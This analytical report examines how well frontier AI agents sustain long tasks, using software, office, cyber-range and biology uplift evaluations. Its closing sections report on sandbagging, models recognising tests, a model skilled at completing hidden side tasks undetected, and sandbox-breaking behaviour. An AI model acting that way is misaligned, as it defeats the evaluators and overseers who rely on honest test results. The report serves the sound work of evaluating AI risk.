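The adjustment matters a lot because he uses an 80% success rate. Suppose one request in ten is impossible for reasons unrelated to its length. The agents must then succeed at 89% of the remaining requests to reach 80% overall. On a curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.5's, that divides the 80% length by about 3.2 but the 50% length by only about 1.5. If one request in five were impossible, no agent, however capable, could reach 80% on tasks of any practical length.

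The choice of success rate also affects how fast the agents seem to be improving. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. OpenAI's published success rates for March and October allow a rough check, which treats every task in a length band as if it were at the band's midpoint and draws the kind of curve METR uses through the two bands.

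| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% length doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% length hardly changed. The exact numbers are unreliable because the curve is based on only two bands, and the 80% lengths are far below both. But they suggest that the agents improved a lot on long tasks and much less at finishing short ones dependably. A fairly constant share of bad requests and broken tools would produce that pattern, and so would careless agents. OpenAI's figures don't show which explanation is right.

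Naam's practical point is sound. Someone who read that models can do a week's work and then gave one a three-hour job at OpenAI would be disappointed more often than not. His broader claim, that the charts are wrong about what AI can do, is weaker because much of the gap he reports depends on an extrapolated benchmark figure, on whose working time is counted, and on a target success rate that a few impossible requests can make unattainable.

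### Research that needs judgement

Agents at OpenAI contribute least to deciding what research is worth doing and whether a result is meaningful. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Some OpenAI researchers told the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

The company also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea to people, with models helping to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers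 in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. Memories of who thought of what are unreliable, but people are more likely to claim too much credit than too little, so the agents' real share could be larger.

METR has tried to test judgement more directly. In tests that Kinniment and colleagues published in November, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

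Models have improved at designing evaluations, though. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Since none of the designs was useful, the bar is presumably lower than usefulness, and a design can be competent without being something METR would want to run. METR's staff, who design evaluations for a living, are also demanding judges. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Without a quick and objective score, it is hard to tell whether a model has improved or a judge has become more lenient.

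The philosophy task is short. Scoring an argument doesn't require hundreds of actions or a large collection of files, and a mistake about one argument doesn't affect the next. If models do worse than people at this task, the reason can't be that errors accumulate over many steps.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects, using two questions that other researchers had already worked on. The agents did all the engineering for both, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and people who have already answered a question may be less willing to accept a different answer. Still, the gap between the agents' engineering and their findings fits what OpenAI's researchers describe. An agent can write the code, run the experiment and produce a finished paper, but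 still have chosen the wrong experiment or drawn the wrong conclusion.

Language models may still be able to learn judgement, but it is hard to train by reinforcement learning because it may take a year to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises claims about AI, welcomed METR's open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, but he thinks a full understanding needs much more work.

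### Office work and everyday errands

A similar problem appears in office work. Claude Fable 5 fully solved only 3% of the AA-Briefcase tasks in June, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

The 3% understates the models' ability, because missing one criterion fails the whole task. If a task had 20 criteria and a model met each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 in about 4% of attempts. A report that gets 17 of 20 points right is a good first draft for many purposes, but a bad final version if the reader can't tell which three points are wrong.

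As models get stronger, these errors become harder to notice. Weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable ones, while stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can be found only by combining several sources. An office manager would catch the first kind of failure immediately but might never catch the second. The cost of attempting a task ranges from about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Claude Fable 5.

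UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, describes ShellBench, a newer benchmark that tests agents on personal errands. Its makers, who include The OpenClaw Foundation, Hugging Face and the University of California, Berkeley, drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions between people and agents. The agent has to complete a task with several steps and has access to emails, calendars, spreadsheets, receipts and chats, some of which are out of date or phishing attempts.

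GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.5%. It attempted every task three times under identical conditions and succeeded all three times on fewer than half of them. So even the best agent couldn't be relied on to do most of these tasks unsupervised, although a competent person could do many of them in an afternoon.

Many of the failures involved things the person would have cared about. When a task affected an afternoon when someone had to pick up a child from school, agents failed to account for the pickup 79.5% of the time. In another task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. In a third, which involved laptop handover records, they failed to recognise and hide a confidential banking token in 18.6% of attempts.

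Some of these results depend on the harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% with the Pi harness and 38.1% with Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. The choice of model usually mattered more than the harness, but the harness made a bigger difference for stronger models. Perhaps weak models fail most of these tasks whatever tools they have, while strong ones can make use of better tools. The tests didn't include the harnesses in the companies' own consumer products, where agents could do better or worse.

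### Which tasks fail at the same length?

Long tasks also tend to be messy, so we can't tell from a low score on a real project whether length or messiness is responsible. The best comparisons use the same task and change only one thing about it.

In one such comparison, METR found that agents did worse when someone judged their work as a whole than when a scoring program did. The tasks were no longer, so length can't explain the drop, but more of the real requirements count when a person judges the work. A scoring program checks whether software passes its tests, while a colleague reading the code also notices if nobody else could maintain it or if it doesn't follow the project's conventions.

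On ShellBench, about 10% of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. In those attempts the agent completed all the steps but violated a condition that a careful person would have respected. Across all attempts, the share was 15.7%. These shares are fairly small, and in most ShellBench failures the agent failed to complete the task. Unstated conditions therefore explain some of the gap between test scores and real work, but far from all of it.

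Tasks also seem to be harder when they require combining information from many places. In the AA-Briefcase projects, the stronger models' pass rate was about 15 points lower on items that needed five or more files. If success falls as slowly with task length as it does for Claude Opus 4.5, making a task nearly three times as long would cause a similar drop. However, items that need many files may also be harder in other ways. SWE-CoWork is a better test because it kept the assignments the same, and scattering the requirements made no difference there. Models may now be good at collecting scattered facts but have difficulty drawing the right conclusion from five documents at once.

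OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work doesn't hold job length constant, so monitoring jobs might succeed more often than inference jobs (79% against 25%) simply because they are shorter. Between OpenAI's two length bands for October, the log-odds of success fell by about 0.46 for each doubling of length. The gap between monitoring and inference jobs is about 2.42 in log-odds, which at that rate equals 5.3 doublings. For length alone to explain the gap, inference jobs would have to take nearly 40 times as long as monitoring jobs, for example more than six hours against ten minutes. Some of them may, but the kind of work almost certainly matters too.

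The remaining explanation, and the most common, is that models succeed where a program can check the result and fail where it can't. The judgement tasks and the holistic scoring support this. Inference code and the Erdős problems don't, because inference code has good tests and the Erdős problems are precisely stated. Being able to check results quickly helps in training and helps an agent that can test its own work, but it doesn't supply ideas the model lacks. A manager deciding what to delegate would probably do better to ask separately how hard the hardest part of the job is and how much of what she wants she has written down.

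## How far do models get through a multi-step cyberattack?

An attack on a computer network is a better test of whether an agent can complete long tasks than an office or research project. When an agent fails at one of those projects, it is often hard to tell whether the work was too long or the goals too vague. In a network attack, the agent has a clear goal, which is to reach protected data or take control of important machines. It starts with a little access, and each stage depends on access gained in earlier ones. An observer can count the stages the agent completes, so even a failed attempt shows how far it got.

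The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models on about 95 narrow tasks, which measure specific skills in isolation. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent can attack without harming anyone, to test whether a model can combine such skills over a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level narrow tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

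### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a range that simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts inside the network and has to get data out of a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, each of which can take an agent many actions. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

Agents get credit for partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones and that the score rises with each one the agent reaches. AISI's charts instead show the average number of steps completed. Either measure can distinguish between two models that both fail to finish, but the steps aren't equally hard, so an agent that completes 16 of them hasn't necessarily done half the work.

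Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, slightly better than the 2 of 10 reported earlier in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Together, the two versions of Mythos Preview finished in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the newer one would still have 6 or more of those 9 successes about 18% of the time.

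The Cooling Tower range gives better evidence that the newer version improved. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it, while the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

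The newer version finished the 7-step attack less often than the 32-step one, so step counts can mislead even within one kind of work.

### Single skills and whole attacks

An agent may stall because it lacks the skill for the next stage or because it can't keep a long plan going. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a record of the agent's progress doesn't show which. Comparing models with similar skills can help tell the two causes apart.

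GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, getting only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. If GLM-5.2 really is as skilled as Opus 4.6, it is probably worse at sustaining a long attack.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. AISI has few ranges, and it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. A model could also have a similar average score across many narrow tasks but be weak in the one skill that the next stage of the range required.

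### What a larger budget buys

AISI limits how many tokens, or fragments of words, a model can read and write in each attempt. On The Last Ones, the limit is 100 million. The harness condenses earlier text as the attempt goes on.

Models got further when they could use more tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have kept improving with more. Newer models gain the most from a higher limit, perhaps because stronger models use the extra tokens to try something new instead of repeating failed ideas as weaker models do.

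A similar effect appears on the narrow tasks, where AISI usually sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Six of those tasks take a human expert more than about eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the limit, and when AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time as well. A model that fails a test might therefore have passed with more tokens.

More tokens can't make up for every weakness, though. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, even with the full 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 per attempt. A full attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $1.19, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier, and the extra attempts would help only if some got past the stage where the model usually stalls.

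### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI also uses its narrow tasks to estimate a time horizon for cybersecurity like METR's, mainly at an 80% success rate. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. With the limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. Leaving out any single model keeps this second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI didn't know whether they were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

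The tasks were too short to show how far above the trend the two models were. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even under the token limit. METR had the same problem with its own suite.

AISI keeps the token limit partly because models succeed so often without it that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. Giving every model the same budget also makes models from different years easier to compare. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit probably makes progress look slower than it is.

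Factors other than length also made the narrow tasks hard. In April, Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. The newer version solved all the longest tasks with a twentieth of that limit, though some of this difference may come from improvements between the versions.

Other estimates of the growth rate are similar. Lyptus Research used METR's method and tested ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024, excluding Mythos Preview.

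The horizons themselves differ more. Lyptus estimates Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about three hours on cyber tasks, while METR estimates about 12 hours on a suite of mostly software tasks. Lyptus allowed only two million tokens per task, which may explain part of the gap.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The range simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research, and the agent has to take control of the systems in the company's research network. AISI had deliberately built vulnerabilities into its earlier ranges. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no planted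 route, so the agent has to find one the designers didn't intend.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded, as Mathur also reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

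Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model will always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty. Even so, the result is a big change from April, when the best model finished 3 of 10 attempts against a much weaker network.

The newer model was also faster and cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The hours given here are running times, which are different from time horizons.

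GPT-6 Astra succeeds at this every time but completes few of the chained software projects in *Multi-step SWE*. One likely reason is that mistakes did less harm on the range. In a software project, an early mistake stays in the code, and the agent may not notice it until a later request exposes it. On the range, a failed attempt often leaves the network unchanged, and the agent quickly learns that it didn't work. AISI describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. An agent working this way can be wrong many times and still finish, as long as it has enough tokens left.

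GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opportunities to retry, so it must have lacked something else. The difference is not obvious from short tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports average success of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol on small, separate challenges that simulate attacks on networks. A small advantage on each part of an attack can become a large one over the whole, but GPT-5.6 Sol may instead have been unable to come up with one idea that every successful route required. The short challenges also can't show how much better GPT-6 Astra is, because it got a perfect score on them.

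### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to an attack. Nobody guided the agents on either range. For Zero Energy, the model developers' usual safeguards against helping with cyberattacks were turned off.

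Neither range fully tests whether an agent can break in from outside. The Last Ones starts the agent inside the network by design. On Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. Help Net Security also reports that the simulated network was smaller than a typical company's, had no real users or cloud services, and ran without a standard Windows protection.

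The absence of defenders matters more the longer an attack takes. If a security team had a 5% chance of catching an agent in any given hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra's median) would escape notice about 45% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra's median) about 11% of the time. The real chance of detection could be much higher or lower, but a model that always succeeds on an undefended network could still fail on most defended ones.

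Defenders also make retrying less likely to work. A model that finishes 30% of its attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But on a defended network, the first failed attempt might alert someone who closes the route the model was using.

Irregular's results suggest that models have improved much less at avoiding detection than at the rest of an attack. On challenges that test evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although one model always solved Zero Energy and the other never did. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

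Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, while AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network. These statements are compatible because "hardened" covers many levels of protection and the two organisations tested different targets. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The range had no defenders, but that is little reassurance to a company that runs old software and has nobody watching for intruders.

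The tests may also understate what the models can do, since a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is reasonable for this network, but the models might do worse on a defended one.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had got into the systems of real organisations during testing. These incidents show that some live networks are vulnerable, as the ranges are, but they don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

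### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution. It first placed a model at Critical in September.

According to OpenAI, reaching Critical means that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without human direction, even in many well-protected systems. Working without direction depends on the ability to handle long tasks as much as on cyber skill, so a model that can do every part of an attack but needs a person to choose the next step would not meet this condition.

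As long as its models seemed to fall short of this, OpenAI could rely partly on that limit, because someone who got past a model's safeguards would still have had to supply some of the skill or planning. This is an inability argument, a claim that a model is safe in some respect because tests show it can't do the harmful task.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) describes internal tests of the unreleased Astra model over the previous few days. The night before, the results and experts' assessments had led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. This did not show that Astra had them, but it meant OpenAI could no longer use their absence as a reason to think the model was safe.

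OpenAI's later tests also show how hard it is to establish such a limit. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported, which is evidence of a more dangerous ability than the one the test was meant to measure.

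By September, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model with stronger safeguards against harmful cyber actions, isolated its internal systems more strictly, and began monitoring everything the model does on those systems, including its chain of thought. A new model of this kind must also pass an alignment evaluation before anyone at OpenAI can use it. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for its tests, so the Zero Energy results give some idea of what an attacker could do if those safeguards failed.

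## Do models fail at long biological and chemical work, and does that limit misuse?

A leading model outscored 94% of the specialists who took one test of practical virology. But novices advised by models of the same generation nearly always failed to complete a multi-week project in a real laboratory. That failure is reassuring only if its cause will last and the people who might misuse a model resemble those novices.

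### Advice at the bench

In a laboratory, the model usually gives advice and a person carries it out, whereas a software agent does the work itself. Much of the laboratory skill is physical, such as handling cells without contaminating them. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and struggle to put into words, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. The model also has only what the person types or photographs to work from, and a beginner may not know which details matter.

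Feedback is slower in laboratory work than in programming. A programmer can run a test in seconds, but cells take days to grow, and a routine check on a sample can take until the next day. Someone who gets one result each working day has about 40 chances to learn from a mistake in eight weeks, while a coding agent can get that many in an hour.

Mistakes in the laboratory also surface late. A sample mishandled on Monday may look normal until a test on Friday, after several steps have relied on it. Unlike a failed attempt on AISI's Zero Energy network, a failed attempt there uses up days and materials, and may not reveal which step went wrong.

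### A trial with 153 novices

Few studies have tested whether models help people with such work. Small studies by OpenAI and RAND in 2024 looked at planning and finding information, not laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

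The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence representing the essential steps in producing a virus. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors didn't know which participants had used a model.

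Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The models made no statistically significant difference to any individual task either. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested only for a benefit and compared several tasks.

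Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and a lower chance of success, but the estimated probability of a benefit was about 85%.

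People with models also got further before they stopped. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But neither group found any single model as helpful as YouTube. Between week two and week eight, the model group's belief that models were helping fell, while the other group's belief that models would have helped rose.

### What so few completions can show

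The trial was too small to show that models made no difference. The two groups differed by one completion, and in the group where four of 77 people succeeded, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised completion to about 17%.

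The result is evidence against a very large effect. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40.4% of the people with models would complete the core sequence, compared with 18.8% of those without. At that rate, about 31 people in the model group would have completed it, but only four did. A separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27% with models and 12% without. Both the researchers and the panel expected beginners to do much better than they did, with or without a model.

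Even a low completion rate can leave a substantial risk. If 20 people each had an independent 5.2% chance of finishing, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one would finish. Some of those who failed might also have succeeded with more than eight weeks.

On the other hand, completing the core sequence is far from making a weapon. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and worked on the tasks separately without having to join them into one project. Novices who fail at this easier version would very probably fail at the whole project.

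### Tests on paper and on computer

Models look much more capable on question-and-answer tests. The Virology Capabilities Test asks 279 questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong, 172 of which include images. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

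*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave this test and seven others to 57 novices. Some worked with several models and some with only the internet, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts who used the internet but no models scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%, those without 10.4%, and experts 31.0%.

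These scores may look low because the marking is strict, as it was for the AA-Briefcase projects. A person has to identify every correct statement in a list to get a question right. The comparison with experts is less reliable because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices may have had longer.

Across all the tests, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to 17% with them, or roughly 3.4 times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, so 3.4 is the fairer number to compare with the laboratory trial's 1.4.

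Models alone often did even better than novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%, about half as much.

### Why the two kinds of result diverge

Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the gap can't be due to one study using better models. The obvious explanation is that laboratory work, unlike the tests, requires manual skill. The popularity of YouTube supports this, since a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

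But physical skill doesn't explain all of the results. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard for novices because it relies heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half succeeded with the internet alone. It was also the task on which models seemed to help most. Models did badly at molecular cloning, which is partly desk work. Participants needed them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, and the models often got both wrong. Participants with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

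A beginner is also less likely to notice such an error. An expert can reject a bad recommendation or ask a better question, while a novice may order the material and discover the mistake a week later. One wrong material in the trial could do more harm to the result than one wrong answer on a test, because it could stop all the work that depended on it.

The two studies also measure different kinds of help. In the computer study, models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. If so, models had mostly been helping people find and understand information, and were less useful once people had it. An omitted instruction and some refusals by the models make this result less certain.

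The cloning errors will probably be the first of these obstacles to disappear, because a program can partly check sequence analysis, and models have improved quickly at tasks that can be checked this way. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model led on most of its life-science benchmarks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it is unknown how much the improvement helps beginners in the laboratory.

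### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that Anthropic believes limits the development of novel weapons.

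Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, judges "with some uncertainty" that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion about that model. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

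The newest evidence comes from Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the results of an exercise in which people used the model on long research tasks and graders scored their reports. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

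Still, no report produced with this model or earlier ones has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but had "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as new ideas. The best report came from a team that already had expertise in the subject, which fits Anthropic's view that the model helps experts but doesn't replace them.

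Mythos 5.2 can do work that would otherwise take weeks, but it still makes bad choices about what is worth doing. OpenAI's researchers made the same complaint about their coding agents. In both cases, poor judgement seems to be a bigger problem than the number of steps.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in that family as High for biological and chemical risk. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for High if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The biology tests OpenAI lists for the earlier GPT-5.5 include questions on protocols, tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. These questions are closer to the Virology Capabilities Test than to Anthropic's graded projects.

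### When the companies stopped relying on inability

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped relying on the argument that their models were unable to help people make known weapons, though no one had yet shown that models gave novices much practical help. In May, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to require stronger safeguards. In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

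Participants in the laboratory trial used both of these models, though GPT-5 became available only in the later weeks. The trial's result is compatible with the companies' caution, because the companies asked whether they could rule out serious help, and the trial did not rule out a 2.6-fold effect.

A developer that can't argue its model is incapable of this work has to rely more on stopping people from getting the model's help. In the computer study, 89.6% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Developers have since added stronger ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the publicly available version of that model, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks. The novices' experience in 2025 doesn't show how well these newer blocks work.

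### Can tests show that a model is unable to help?

The inability argument survives for novel weapons. It needs four premises:

- The test covers the dangerous task and the people who might attempt it.
- The testers brought out the best performance the model is capable of, which researchers call adequate elicitation.
- The model did not underperform on purpose.
- The model falls far enough short that it won't become dangerous before the next test.

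The laboratory trial covers the task reasonably well, and because it is easier than the real task, failure at it is informative. But it covers only beginners working alone. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. A trained scientist can recognise a bad recommendation and already has the practical skill that the novices lacked, so the trial provides very little evidence about how much a model would help one.

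Anthropic's exercise includes experts, but what it can show depends on how the company defines the threshold. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, criticizes Anthropic for narrowing the CB-2 threshold in May. It had covered significant help to people seeking novel weapons, and now covers only replacing scarce, world-leading specialists. A model that cut an expert team's work from three weeks to two days might not meet the new threshold, because the experts would still be necessary. The criticism seems fair, because speed matters to any project short of time or skilled people, even if it can't make a bad plan work.

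Participants in the trial got less help from the models than the models could have given. They had four hours of general training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph, although the model had no other way to see their work. The people who used models more didn't do better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped. Unskilled use should count when estimating what an ordinary beginner would achieve. But misuse takes only one person who is unusually good at getting help from a model, so scores from average users or with bad tools are a poor guide to that risk. Participants in Anthropic's latest exercise reported significant operational problems that came from the products and tools around the model, and not necessarily from the model itself.

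Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would undermine any test. Anthropic found none when it monitored Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. A model would need to recognise tests to fail them on purpose, but recognising them doesn't necessarily mean that it does so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists test awareness that goes unnoticed as one limit of the company's misalignment assessment.

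Some evidence suggests that sandbagging does not explain the weak research plans. The same poor judgement appears in ordinary work at OpenAI, where a model would gain nothing by hiding its ability. A model that showed excellent judgement everywhere except in weapons-related tests would be far more suspicious.

The size of the margin is much harder to determine. The graders' estimate of the work saved nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, which were released less than two months apart, while the best feasibility score stayed at 3 out of 10. The margin is shrinking fast by the first measure but may not be shrinking at all by the second. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed its mind. Without knowing that, nobody outside the company can tell how close a model is to CB-2.

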